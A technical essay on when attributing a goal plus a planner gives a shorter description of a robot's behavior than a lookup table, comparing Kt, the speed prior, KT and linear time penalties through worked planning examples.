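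Feedback lowers difficulty in this framework too. In one example task, the agent guesses a sequence of actions and gets a reward after each correct one. The best policy is to guess each action until the reward comes and then move on to the next, so the tries for each action add up instead of multiplying. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* generalizes this to a task with two parts that an agent can solve separately, where the search has 2^L₁ + 2^L₂ candidates instead of 2^(L₁+L₂). For two parts of 500 bits each, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates falls from 1,000 to 501.

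Chance raises difficulty because one success doesn't prove that a policy is good. Hernández-Orallo therefore multiplies the steps of each run by the number of runs needed to check a policy. If a planner had to test every plan 100 times, its Kt would rise by just under 7 bits, while the table's would stay the same.

Difficulty, unlike the Kt complexity of a given behavior, is a property of the task, so any acceptable policy will do. For getting out of mazes, the shortest policy on Hernández-Orallo's list is to follow the right-hand wall. An observer describing a robot that took some other route can't substitute that policy. A task can thus be easy even when a particular way of doing it takes thousands of bits to describe.

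Hernández-Orallo also warns against judging difficulty from a single instance, since a lookup table can then just store the answer. If a test contains only the question 6/3, or only 1252/626, the policy "answer 2" gets full marks, and a division algorithm would only make the program longer. A fixed plan is a single instance in this sense, which is why the goal needs hundreds of free choices to beat the table even with a fast planner. If the test draws from many divisions, the table needs an entry for each, while the algorithm stays the same length.

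## Finding the break-even horizon for policies that react

For a fixed plan, a goal plus exhaustive search can at best tie with the table, because the search and the table both add about log₂ A bits per step. A policy that reacts to observations needs a table with many more entries. The robot with four moves and a bump sensor needs an action for each possible history of bumps, N = 2^T − 1 in all, so each extra step roughly doubles its table.

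Letting policies react to observations doesn't help the goal-plus-planner description if the planner searches exhaustively. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) represents a policy as a tree, with an action at every node and a branch for every observation. A three-step policy with two possible observations has 7 nodes, so with four actions there are 4^7 = 16,384 such policies. With A actions and N nodes, there are A^N. Trying them all, at about N steps each, adds N log₂ A + log₂ N bits, which equals the table's total. The goal-plus-planner description is therefore again m bits worse. At T = 9, the table's total is 1,031 bits and the goal's is 2,031.

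### Choosing the last action first

Backward induction finds the best policy without trying every policy. It starts with the last action, works out the best choice in each situation the robot might face at that point, and then does the same for the action before it. Minimax works the same way for games, with an opponent in place of chance.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot delivers coffee and mail. After each action it earns 3 points if nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 point if no mail is waiting. Delivering mail always works. Delivering coffee works only three times in ten, but after a failure the robot still has the coffee and can try again. Suppose the robot is holding both and has two actions left.

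The last action comes first:

- If the robot has already delivered the mail, it should try the coffee. It then earns 4 points with probability 0.3 and 1 point otherwise, which averages 1.9.
- If it has already delivered the coffee, it should deliver the mail and earn 4 points.
- If it has tried the coffee and failed, the mail is worth 1 point and another try with the coffee is worth 0.9 on average, so it should deliver the mail.

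The robot should start with the mail, which earns 1 point at once and an average of 1.9 later, for a total of 2.9. Starting with the coffee earns 3 + 4 points with probability 0.3 and 0 + 1 with probability 0.7, which averages 2.8.

Choosing what the robot should do after a failed coffee delivery took one comparison, between 1 and 0.9, which didn't need repeating later in the calculation. Exhaustive search would repeat it for every combination of choices elsewhere in the policy, even though what the robot would do after a success doesn't affect what it should do after a failure. The number of options to check is therefore the sum of the options for each observation instead of their product, as it was for the lock that gave feedback on each wheel.

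For the robot with four moves and a bump sensor, the numbers are:

| Steps | Entries in the policy | Possible policies | Options that backward induction compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 292 |
| 9 | 511 | 4 · 10^307 | 77 million |

The last column counts sequences of actions and observations that end in an action. Aras and colleagues point out that the number of these sequences is only exponential in the horizon T, while the number of policies is doubly exponential. Taking the logarithm removes one exponential from each, so the bits for exhaustive search grow exponentially with T, as the table's do, and the bits for backward induction grow in proportion to T.

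The full tree, including the observation after the last action, has (AO)^T branches. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives this as the running time of the search and calls it unacceptable for all but tiny horizons. The paper's planner samples some of the branches instead. But under Kt, the full search adds only T log₂(AO) bits, or 3 bits per step for our robot.

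### Nine steps

With m = 1,000, the totals in bits are:

| Horizon T | Lookup table | Goal plus backward induction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 518 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 1,031 | 1,027 |
| 10 | 2,056 | 1,030 |
| 20 | 2,097,170 | 1,060 |

The break-even horizon is nine steps, but the goal leads there by only 4 bits, which means little. If each branch took 100 computation steps instead of one, the goal's total would rise by almost 7 bits and the table would still be ahead at T = 9. At T = 10 the goal leads by more than a thousand bits, and no reasonable way of counting steps would erase that lead.

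To see what determines the break-even horizon, compare the two sums. The table takes N log₂ A bits plus log₂ N for reading, and the goal takes m + T log₂ A + T log₂ O. With two or more observations, log₂ N is within a few bits of T log₂ O, so these terms nearly cancel. The goal wins when

(N − T) log₂ A > m

A single run of the robot uses T entries of its policy. The time for backward induction adds about as many bits as storing those T actions would. The planner also produces the other N − T entries, the responses to bumps that didn't happen on that run, without adding any more bits. If only one observation is possible, then N = T, the left side is zero, and the goal plus a search never beats the lookup table, as with fixed plans.

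Since N is (O^T − 1)/(O − 1), we can solve for T if we ignore the small term T log₂ A:

T ≈ log_O (1 + (O − 1) m / log₂ A)

For our robot, the break-even horizon is log₂ 501, or just under 9. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the length of the goal and planner raises it by about one step. With a planner of a million bits, the goal beats the lookup table from T = 20. The horizon is shorter when the sensor has more possible observations. With ten, the goal beats the table from T = 4, and with a thousand, from T = 2.

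This also makes the choice of machine matter less. Suppose another programming language adds 9,000 bits to the planner and nothing to the table. For a fixed plan in a maze, that would raise the number of free choices even a fast planner needs to beat the table from about 510 to more than 5,000. For the reacting robot, it would raise the break-even horizon from 9 steps to 13.

All this assumes that the whole policy is available to describe. An observer who has watched a single ten-step run can store its actions in 20 bits. The goal gives a shorter description of the observed actions only after the runs have covered about 511 of the 1,023 possible histories. If the robot bumps into something at random half the time, covering that many histories takes nearly 200 runs.

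Kt penalizes running time only lightly, as long horizons show. At T = 30, the table has about a billion entries and takes 268 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The planner's search tree has 8^30 branches, and a machine that processed a billion of them per second would need nearly three times the age of the universe. The goal-plus-planner description still has the lower Kt, at 1,090 bits compared with more than two billion for the table. If the penalty were proportional to running time instead of its logarithm, the table would have the lower total at long horizons, because 8^T grows faster than 2^T.

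Better search methods can make the planner much faster, but they barely lower its Kt. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) suggests computing upper and lower bounds on the value of a branch, so that the planner can skip branches that cannot be best. If this makes the search a thousand times faster, Kt falls by only about 10 bits.

### One action for each place

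If the robot can see where it is, its policy can give one action per cell, and the table grows with the number of cells instead of the number of histories.

An open field is divided into square cells, with a charger in the middle. Four cells are one move from the charger, eight are two moves away, twelve are three moves away, and so on. There are 2T² + 2T + 1 cells within T moves of the charger, counting its own. OEIS, the online catalog of integer sequences, lists the same numbers as counts of grid points with |x| + |y| ≤ T. The robot may start on any of these cells, so its policy has to cover them all.

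Value iteration is backward induction for states. Each cell stores an estimate of its distance to the charger. The charger stays at 0, and every other cell starts at infinity. In each sweep, the planner sets each of these other cells to 1 plus the smallest number among its neighbors. After one sweep, the four cells nearest the charger are certain to be correct, and after T sweeps, so is every cell within T moves of it. The policy is then to move to the neighbor with the smallest number.

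When each action leads to only a few possible next states, the time for a sweep grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of actions, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain. With S cells, T sweeps take about S · A · T steps. Breadth-first search outward from the charger would save the factor T, which is 4 bits at T = 16, but value iteration also works if the robot sometimes slips. With m = 1,000 the totals are:

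| Horizon T | Cells | Lookup table | Goal plus value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 450 | 1,013 |
| 15 | 481 | 971 | 1,015 |
| 16 | 545 | 1,099 | 1,015 |
| 50 | 5,101 | 10,214 | 1,020 |

The goal wins from T = 16. The table takes about 4T² bits, so the break-even horizon is close to half the square root of m. It grows faster than the logarithm for histories but much more slowly than the threshold for a fixed plan, which is proportional to m:

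| m in bits | Policy over bump histories | Policy over cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 500 |

Boutilier and colleagues note that tree search may examine the same state many times, while dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, handles it once per stage. For the fixed plan in the maze, merging paths that led to the same cell turned a tie into a win. Merging matters much less for a policy over cells. A planner that searched all 4^16 move sequences separately from each of the 545 cells would take more than two trillion steps instead of 35,000, but its total would be about 1,041 bits, still less than the table's 1,099.

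Some goals make the best action depend on the time left. In the coffee example, a robot that starts empty-handed should fetch the mail if it has two actions left, because it is certain to deliver it in time. With three actions left, it should fetch the coffee, because it will have two chances to deliver it. A table for such a policy needs separate entries for different times. If our robot starts in the middle of the field and a move sometimes fails, then after t attempts it could be on any cell within t moves of its start. Over ten steps, that makes 670 combinations of cell and time, and the goal beats the table from T = 10 instead of T = 16.

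A state can also be a set of yes-or-no features rather than a place, such as whether the robot has coffee and whether somebody is waiting for it. Each new feature doubles the number of states and the size of the table, but value iteration's running time adds only 1 more bit, or 2 if any state can lead to any other. With four actions and 20 sweeps, the goal and search together take fewer bits than the table once there are nine features.

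### When the goal loses

The simplest reason a goal loses to a table is that there is too little behavior to describe. At T = 8, the bump robot's table takes about half as many bits as the goal and planner. A table over 25 squares takes about 55 bits in total however long the robot runs, unless the policy depends on the time left.

A full table of histories can be a poor way to store a policy, so a goal that beats the table may still lose to another program. Suppose the bump robot starts on a known square of its 25-square grid and its moves have predictable results. It can then work out its position from the free map and its own moves. If its policy depends only on that position, a program can combine a 25-entry table with code that tracks the robot's square. If the tracking code takes 300 bits, this program beats the goal at T = 10 and still beats it at T = 100, even though the goal beats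 the full table at T = 9.

When the robot is unsure where it is, the tracking code has to keep a probability for each square. This list, called a belief state, contains everything in the history that matters for the next action. But different histories can lead to many different belief states, and then the policy may need nearly as many entries as before.

The goal may also leave much of the policy open, such as what the robot does once it reaches its charger. If the goal settles only a tenth of the bits in the history table and the robot's other choices follow no pattern, the program has to store the remaining nine tenths. The break-even horizon then rises only from 9 to 13, because the part that the goal settles also doubles with each step.

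Planning is harder for teams. If two robots can't tell each other what they observe, one robot's best response to a bump depends on what the other would do after observations the first never sees, so the planner can no longer choose each table entry separately. Aras and colleagues report that finding the best policies for two or more such agents is NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. No known planner avoids doubly exponential time in the worst case, so the goal plus a search can again tie with the table. Their method was much faster than earlier ones on small problems. It solved one five-step benchmark in 25 seconds, while an earlier algorithm took 100,000 seconds, but that speedup lowers Kt by only 12 bits.

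On a field without obstacles, the goal beats the table from T = 16, but a third program beats both. "Move sideways until you are in line with the charger, then move straight toward it" is a short rule that needs no planner. The case for attributing a goal is stronger if the ground is uneven and the free map shows which cells are muddy. The best route then winds around the mud, and a short rule probably can't reproduce it. Value iteration might need twice as many sweeps to find the detours, which adds 1 bit.

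A thermostat is the standard example of this problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance, his term for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) place it on a "knife edge" in *Agents and Devices* because the rule "if it's colder than the setting, heat" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

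Suppose the thermostat distinguishes 100 temperatures and can turn the heating on or off. The full table of histories grows a hundredfold with each step, so a goal with a 1,000-bit planner beats it from T = 3. At T = 10 the table has about 10^18 entries, and the goal's total is 1,076 bits. But a rule that looks only at the current temperature might take 50 bits, and printing all the entries with it adds 60 more, for a total of about 110. Beating the table is therefore not evidence for the goal, since this simple rule does far better than either.

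The comparison is close again if the planner's code doesn't count. If the goal alone also takes 50 bits, its total is 126, and a difference of 16 bits is too small to decide anything. An observer who already uses the same planner to describe many other systems might reasonably count only the goal. An observer describing a single thermostat would waste 950 bits on the planner.

A reactive system can still be easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By contrast, a mechanical description of the robots in their experiments distinguishes only 24 situations, each defined by the last move and the kind of cell in front. A full table of a robot's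 reactions takes 48 bits. If a robot turns right at every wall, the table describes it completely, and a 1,000-bit goal and planner would be a longer description.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses what he calls the unity condition to discuss the thermostat. He contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiological account would find anything common to these behaviors but absent from behavior unrelated to food. If he is right, a mechanical description needs a separate rule for each behavior. If each rule takes 100 bits and the planner's running time adds 30 bits, the goal of getting food becomes the shorter description at the eleventh rule.

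## Changing the weight on the logarithm of time: the speed prior

Levin complexity charges one bit for each doubling of running time. To see how much depends on that rate, we can replace it with a *time weight* w, so that a program p that runs for t steps costs

|p| + w log₂ t

With w = 0, running time doesn't count, as in K, and with w = 1 it has the same weight as in Kt. The best-known measure in between is the speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002 and which has w = 1/2. People often summarize the speed prior as program length plus the logarithm of running time, but that is a summary of Kt.

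### Why the speed prior counts length twice

A prior assigns probabilities to possible data before anyone has seen them. The speed prior is a modification of the Solomonoff prior, M. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints something that begins with x. The random bits begin with a program p with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so short programs contribute most, however long they run.

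For the speed prior, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe it, the monkey first has to spell out a limit on the running time and then types the program. If the program is still running at the limit, its output doesn't count. The limit takes the form of a phase of universal search. The monkey picks phase i with probability 2^(−i), and in that phase a program of |p| bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps. The prior is therefore

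S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the second sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i.

The name S_Fast comes from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, who also found a simpler form for it. A program with running time t first finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. The monkey picks that phase with a probability of about 2^(−|p|)/t and types the program with probability 2^(−|p|). The program also finishes in every later phase, but each of these is half as likely as the one before, so together they only double the total. Up to a constant factor,

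S_Fast(x) = Σₚ 2^(−2|p|)/t

Length counts twice because the monkey is less likely to type a long program and because a long program gets a smaller share of the phase. If the monkey chose a time limit for the program itself, whatever its length, the second effect would disappear. The result would be the variant that Filan and colleagues propose:

S_Kt(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)/t

The negative logarithm of a term in S_Kt is |p| + log₂ t, the quantity that Kt minimizes. For S_Fast it is 2|p| + log₂ t, which is twice |p| + ½ log₂ t. Halving every value doesn't change the order of the programs, so S_Fast gives the same ranking as w = 1/2.

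A 3-bit program that needs 128 steps has the same weight in S_Kt as an 8-bit program that needs 4 steps or a 10-bit program that needs 1 step. In S_Fast, the 3-bit program has 32 times the weight of the 8-bit program and 128 times the weight of the 10-bit program.

The halving does affect how decisive a lead is. If a goal leads a table by 10 bits at w = 1/2, its term in S_Fast is about a million times larger than the table's, rather than a thousand times.

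*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay on whether such priors would help make AI systems safe, applies the name more loosely to a whole class of measures. Some combine program length with running time at an adjustable rate, and others count the gates or layers of a circuit. A writer who makes a claim about "the speed prior" may therefore be assuming any value of w.

### Adding up programs instead of taking the best

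A prior adds up the weights of all the programs that print x, while Kt uses only the best one. If a thousand versions of a goal and planner, all of equal length and speed, print the same policy, together they have about as much weight in S_Kt as a single program that is 10 bits shorter. In S_Fast they match a program only 5 bits shorter, because each bit of length counts double.

When running time isn't penalized, the total weight of all the programs that produce a string never differs much from the weight of the best one. According to the coding theorem, if some algorithm produces x with probability δ, then K(x) is at most log₂(1/δ) plus a constant. Lu and Oliveira explain that the proof needs unlimited running time, and nobody knows how to extend it to Kt. They report a version for rKt, which lets programs toss coins, but it has an extra factor of 2. If an efficient algorithm produces a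 string with probability 2^(−1,000), the theorem guarantees only that the string's rKt is at most about 2,000 bits, plus smaller terms. So, as far as anyone has proved, a behavior could be fairly likely under a time-limited prior without any single description that accounts for its probability.

Even when we add up programs under S_Kt, exhaustive search for a fixed plan can at best match a single lookup table. By the Kraft inequality, all the programs that need at least t steps contribute at most 1/t in total. Exhaustive search takes about A^T · T steps, so all the exhaustive planners together contribute at most about 1/(A^T · T), even if every possible goal leads to the same plan. The lookup table alone contributes about 2^(−T log₂ A)/T, which is also 1/(A^T · T).

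### Break-even horizons for other weights

For a fixed plan of T actions, the goal plus exhaustive search costs m + w(T log₂ A + log₂ T), and the lookup table costs T log₂ A + w log₂ T. The two terms in log₂ T cancel, so the goal breaks even at

T = m / ((1 − w) log₂ A)

With m = 1,000 and four possible moves, the horizons and the totals at 1,000 steps are:

| Measure | w | Table at T = 1,000 | Goal at T = 1,000 | Break-even horizon |
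|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| S_Fast | 1/2 | 2,005 | 2,005 | 1,000 |
| No common name | 0.9 | 2,009 | 2,809 | 5,000 |
| Kt, S_Kt | 1 | 2,010 | 3,010 | None |
| No common name | 2 | 2,020 | 5,020 | None |

Each extra move adds log₂ A bits to the table and w log₂ A bits to the search. If w is below 1, the gap between them shrinks with every move. At w = 1 it stays at m bits, and above 1 it widens. Kt uses w = 1, so a slightly lower weight can change which description needs fewer bits for long plans. At w = 0.99, the goal plus search would need fewer bits than the table from 50,000 moves. An observer who has no particular reason to add 1 bit per doubling of time instead of 0.99 can't say whether this planner ever needs fewer bits than the table.

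A faster planner has the same effect as a lower weight. If the planner takes A^(cT) steps, wc replaces w in the formula. A planner that searches from both ends until the two searches meet has c = 1/2, so under S_Fast it breaks even at 667 moves instead of 1,000. For this planner the border is at w = 2.

For the robot with four moves and a bump sensor, the weight hardly matters, provided the planner uses backward induction:

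| Measure | Table at T = 8 | Goal at T = 8 | Table at T = 9 | Goal at T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 510 | 1,000 | 1,022 | 1,000 |
| S_Fast | 514 | 1,012 | 1,026 | 1,014 |
| Kt | 518 | 1,024 | 1,031 | 1,027 |

The break-even horizon is nine steps under all three weights, although the goal's lead there shrinks from 22 bits to 4. The weight would have to exceed 1.2 to move the horizon to ten steps, and 52 to move it to eleven. Each extra step adds 3w bits for planning time but doubles the size of the table, so even a very high weight raises the break-even horizon by only a few steps.

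The other fast planners give similar results. For the policy over cells around a charger, the goal beats the table from T = 16 under all three measures. For a route through a maze of a million cells, breadth-first search beats the table from about 500 free choices under K and about 510 under Kt.

But the choice of weight matters again if the planner can't split the problem into parts. If it tries every complete policy for the bump robot, the formula for fixed plans applies to the number of entries in the policy, N, instead of the number of steps. To beat the table, the goal needs 500 entries under K (9 steps), 1,000 under S_Fast (10 steps) and 5,000 at w = 0.9 (13 steps), and under Kt it never wins. The same is true, in the worst case, of the known planners for teams of robots that can't share their observations. A goal that stays 1,000 bits behind the table under Kt can still beat it under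 S_Fast from about ten steps onward.

### What could justify a weight

Schmidhuber based the speed prior on the postulate that all data that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most the order of 1/t. Whatever process generates our observations is assumed to have limited computing resources, so data that take very long to compute should be rare. Treating this as a claim about physics, Schmidhuber predicts on the website Serious Science that the apparent randomness of beta decay comes from a fast pseudorandom generator, and that universal quantum computers won't work well at large scale because they would need too many resources. *Musings on the Speed Prior* takes physics as evidence against speed priors, because quantum mechanics is compact to write down but hard to simulate, and there is no sign that nature uses the known shortcuts.

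The postulate does not determine w. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt also satisfies the postulate, using the Kraft argument that ruled out exhaustive search. We can generalize their proof to priors that give each program the weight 2^(−a|p|)/t^b, so that w = b/a. The bound of 1/t holds whenever a and b are both at least 1, which still allows w to be any positive number.

Under both priors, if one program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, for every n, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) eventually contribute a negligible share of the sequence's weight. So as a plan gets longer, a fast planner eventually outweighs a slow one that produces the same plan, however much longer the fast planner's code is. Suppose a clever planner takes 2,000 bits including its goal and needs about one step per move, while exhaustive search takes 1,000 bits. With four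 options at each move, the clever planner has the greater weight once the plan reaches about 500 moves under S_Kt, or about 1,000 under S_Fast.

A prior can also prove its worth by predicting well. Filan and colleagues compare a predictor based on S_Kt with one that knows the true probabilities. If a polynomial-time program can estimate those probabilities to within a constant factor, the expected extra loss of the S_Kt predictor over n predictions is at most

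2D + 2√(L · D)

Here L is the expected loss of the informed predictor, and D grows no faster than log n. If the sequence is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors, so L is zero and the S_Kt predictor makes a logarithmic number of errors.

S_Fast has the same guarantee for sequences generated without chance. When chance is involved, Filan and colleagues' method gives only a bound that grows in proportion to n, which is useless. A sequence of n fair coin tosses has probability 2^(−n). S_Kt assigns it nearly that much, but S_Fast assigns a typical sequence only about the square of that, 2^(−2n), because every unpredictable bit counts twice. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee for random data, but they left the question open.

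The problem is that length counts twice, not that w is 1/2, so this isn't an argument for w = 1. A prior with terms 2^(−|p|)/√t also has w = 1/2, and their proof works for it, since the square root of a polynomial grows no faster than a polynomial. However, this prior violates Schmidhuber's postulate, because the probability of slow data falls only as 1/√t. To satisfy the postulate and keep the proven guarantee for random data, a prior in this family needs a = 1 and b of at least 1, which makes w at least 1. At those weights, exhaustive search never beats the table for a fixed plan. This is a respectable argument for Kt over the speed prior, but it depends on accepting a postulate about where data come from.

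Approximating S_Fast for a string of n bits takes exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for S_Kt. If a polynomial-time program prints the sequence, these times fall to polynomial and exponential. The difference comes from the large number of long programs that run fast. After k phases of universal search, the programs that have not yet finished can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast, but the bound for S_Kt is about 2/k. Halving the bound takes one more phase for S_Fast and twice as many phases for S_Kt.

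Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. If one were, a program could use it to build, in polynomial time, a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the prior assigns the lower probability. A predictor using the prior should make only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time, but it would get every symbol of this one wrong.

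The computation needed to evaluate these priors is a weak reason to prefer S_Fast when choosing between a goal and a table, because the observer already has both programs and needs only their lengths and running times.

### Searching with any trade-off

Universal search finds programs in order of their Kt values. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, starts instead from the user's choice of how to trade program length against running time. The search keeps a list of each program's next step, always executes the step with the lowest value under the user's rule, and adds a new program to the list when the newest one has run its first step.

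The first program to succeed has the lowest score if two conditions hold. Scores must never fall as a program runs longer or as the search moves on to later programs, and the search must eventually run every step of every program. Scoring by length alone, as K does, fails the second condition. The first program's score never rises as it runs, so if it doesn't halt, the search runs it forever.

Any positive w satisfies both conditions if the programs are listed by length. Counting steps as Sun and colleagues do, we can work out how long the search for a program of |p| bits and t steps takes at most, ignoring constant factors:

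- If w is at most 1, it takes 2^(|p|/w) · t steps.
- If w is at least 1, it takes 2^|p| · t^w steps.

For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the bound is about a billion steps at w = 1. It rises to 10^15 at w = 1/2 and 10^12 at w = 2. The weight used in Kt therefore gives the best guarantee. The factor 2^|p| can't be improved much either for methods that learn about a candidate only through its score. Silva analyzes a system with 54 possible operations per slot. In that system, under certain conditions and if the search has no built-in knowledge, the logarithm of the worst-case number of candidates is at least about 99.5% of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

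But the weight that makes a description easiest to find may not suit the person who uses it. Sun and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a short description could raise its length to a power above 1 before adding log₂ t. If the length is squared, the goal plus exhaustive search beats the table for fixed plans of 501 moves or more, which is almost the same result as under K. Even with a power of 1.1, it beats the table from about 900 moves. So Kt, which uses a power of 1, is also on the border in this family of rules.

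Someone who expects to run the program often could instead take a root of the length, which favors fast programs. With the square root, exhaustive search never beats the table for a fixed plan. For the bump robot, backward induction starts to beat the table at T = 11 instead of T = 9.

Hardware is another reason to choose a particular weight. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the human brain has a great deal of local memory but is slow at calculations that must go step by step, which suggests a higher weight for a brain than for a computer. An observer who thinks evolution made an animal's behavior take little computation might also use a high weight to describe that behavior.

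The same essay warns that a strong enough preference for speed selects a table that memorizes everything. It gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. If only neighboring balls collide in the training data, the fastest program checks only neighbors, and it fails once the balls start mixing. A shorter but slower program that checks every pair keeps working. This is a reason to keep w low when attributing goals to predict behavior in new circumstances. A commenter objects that an extreme preference for speed doesn't always favor a table. In a circuit, finding one of n entries takes a number of layers that grows with log n, while a rule such as "copy the last bit of the input" takes the same few layers for any n.

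The weight also affects how long it makes sense to keep looking for a goal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how the shortest known description of some data shrinks as programs get more time, and how likely it is to shrink again after a period without progress. Under the Solomonoff prior, this chance roughly halves with each additional bit of stagnation, on a scale where bits stand for enormous increases in running time. Under the speed prior, the chance is close to zero from the start, so an observer who has found only a lookup table would have little reason to expect a much slower planner to provide a shorter description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber caution that the result is partly an artifact of the extreme running times in their proof, and that the drop is milder for realistic running times.

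Changing w cannot account for how often someone will use a description. Running both programs a thousand times multiplies both running times by a thousand, which adds about 10w bits to each total and leaves the difference unchanged. For repeated use to count against the slower program, the penalty has to grow with the running time itself rather than with its logarithm.

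## Charging for time in proportion

A linear charge needs one extra number, the *price* λ, which is how many bits each computation step adds to a program's total. A program p that runs for t steps then costs

|p| + λt

At λ = 10^−7, ten million steps add as much to the total as one bit of program length. Doubling the running time always adds one bit under Kt, but under a linear penalty it adds little for a fast program and a lot for a slow one, so repeated use penalizes the slower program more.

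The corresponding prior gives each program the weight 2^(−|p| − λt). A computer that runs on random bits and has the same small chance of breaking down at every step produces this weighting. For λ = 10^−7, that chance is about 7 in 100 million.

### KT and the time for one symbol

KT, the best-known linear charge, has λ = 1. In the version of Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, the universal computer U can jump to any bit of a description d and receives a position i and a candidate symbol b. It has to accept exactly when b is the i-th symbol of x:

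KT(x) = min { |d| + t : for all i and b, U with d accepts (i, b) within t steps exactly when xᵢ = b }

The time term counts the steps needed to produce one symbol because printing all n symbols takes at least n steps. If it counted the steps for the whole string, every string of n symbols would have a complexity above n bits at λ = 1, even a million zeros. When only one symbol is timed, the complexity of the zeros is a few dozen bits plus the time to check that i isn't past the end. Allender and colleagues show that KT(x) is at most |x| + c log |x|, so the complexity of a lookup table is never much more than its length.

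For the robot with four moves and a bump sensor, the ten-step table has a KT total of 2,046 bits plus a dozen or so steps. The goal does far worse, because KT counts the slowest answer. Half of the entries are last actions, for which the planner compares only four options. But the first action depends on the whole tree, with 8^10 or about a billion branches. (Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply a version of KT to pairs of planner and reward that counts the whole running time.)

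*Power from Random Strings* proves that KT, when measured on a machine that can consult an oracle for a suitable exponential-time problem, equals ordinary Kt up to a constant factor. An exponential search therefore adds roughly as much to Kt as it would to KT if an oracle did the searching and only writing out the question took time.

KT also depends more on the machine. If a string has a KT of k on one machine, its KT on a universal machine is at most c · k log k for some constant c. For k = 1,000, the logarithm alone is a factor of about 10, so a goal at 1,000 bits and a table at 2,000 are too close to rank.

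KT is closely related to circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. We can feed it a position i in binary and have it output the i-th symbol of x. To turn a program into such a circuit, one lays out its computation step by step in gates. To go back, one writes down the list of gates and evaluates them in order. Allender and colleagues get these bounds, where Size(x) is the number of connections in the smallest circuit:

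- Size(x) ≤ c · KT(x)² · (KT(x)² + log |x|)
- KT(x) ≤ c · Size(x)² · (log Size(x) + log log |x|)

Each gate in a circuit is part of both the description and the computation. A short program can run the same loop a billion times, but a circuit needs new gates for every pass.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out that the relation describes growth with the number of circuit inputs, not with the length of the string. For the bump robot, the input is a history of about T bits, while the table has about 2^T entries. Fortnow gives the matching result that, for yes-or-no problems, the KT of the list of answers grows polynomially with the input length exactly when polynomial-size circuits can solve the problem.

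A planner that needs T³ steps for any one answer would therefore do well under KT. At T = 12 its total is 2,728 bits, compared with about 8,200 for the table, and the gap widens as T grows. Backward induction does poorly because it needs 8^T steps.

### A window of horizons

When the program must output the whole policy, the bump robot's goal takes 1,000 + λ · 8^T bits and its table takes (2 + λ)(2^T − 1). At λ = 1, the goal takes more bits than the table at every horizon. The search alone takes 8 bits to the table's 3 for a single step, and 134 million to 1,533 for nine steps.

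At λ = 10^−7 the totals in bits are:

| Horizon T | Steps in the search | Lookup table | Goal plus backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 million | 510 | 1,002 |
| 9 | 134 million | 1,022 | 1,013 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 2,046 | 1,107 |
| 11 | 8.6 billion | 4,094 | 1,859 |
| 12 | 69 billion | 8,190 | 7,872 |
| 13 | 550 billion | 16,382 | 55,976 |

The goal wins from T = 9 to T = 12 and then loses for good. Under Kt it also started to win at nine steps, but there it never stopped. Each extra step multiplies the table by O and the search by AO, so the search gains on the table by a factor of A. The window closes at about

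T = log_A ( log₂ A / ((O − 1) λ) )

which is 12.1 here. Cheaper computation moves this end slowly. At λ = 10^−9 the last winning horizon is 15, and at 10^−12 it is 20. Dearer computation soon closes the window altogether. At λ = 10^−6 the ten-step search costs 1,074 bits, slightly more than the 1,046 bits by which the table exceeds the goal and planner, and the other horizons are worse.

For a fixed plan, a short goal plus exhaustive search doesn't beat the lookup table at any plan length unless the penalty per step is negligibly small. The table becomes longer than 1,000 bits only at 501 moves, when the search takes about 10^304 steps.

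### How many steps an entry is worth

The same arithmetic works for any planner if we divide its running time by the number of entries it produces. A table uses log₂ A bits per entry. For large policies, a planner can compete with the table only if it needs fewer than about (log₂ A)/λ steps per entry, which is 20 million for four moves at λ = 10^−7. Backward induction needs about 4^T steps per entry, which is 17 million at T = 12, below the limit, and 67 million at T = 13, above it.

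For the field of cells around a charger, value iteration takes S · A · T steps to fill S cells. Leaving out the table's own reading time, the goal wins when

S (log₂ A − λAT) > m

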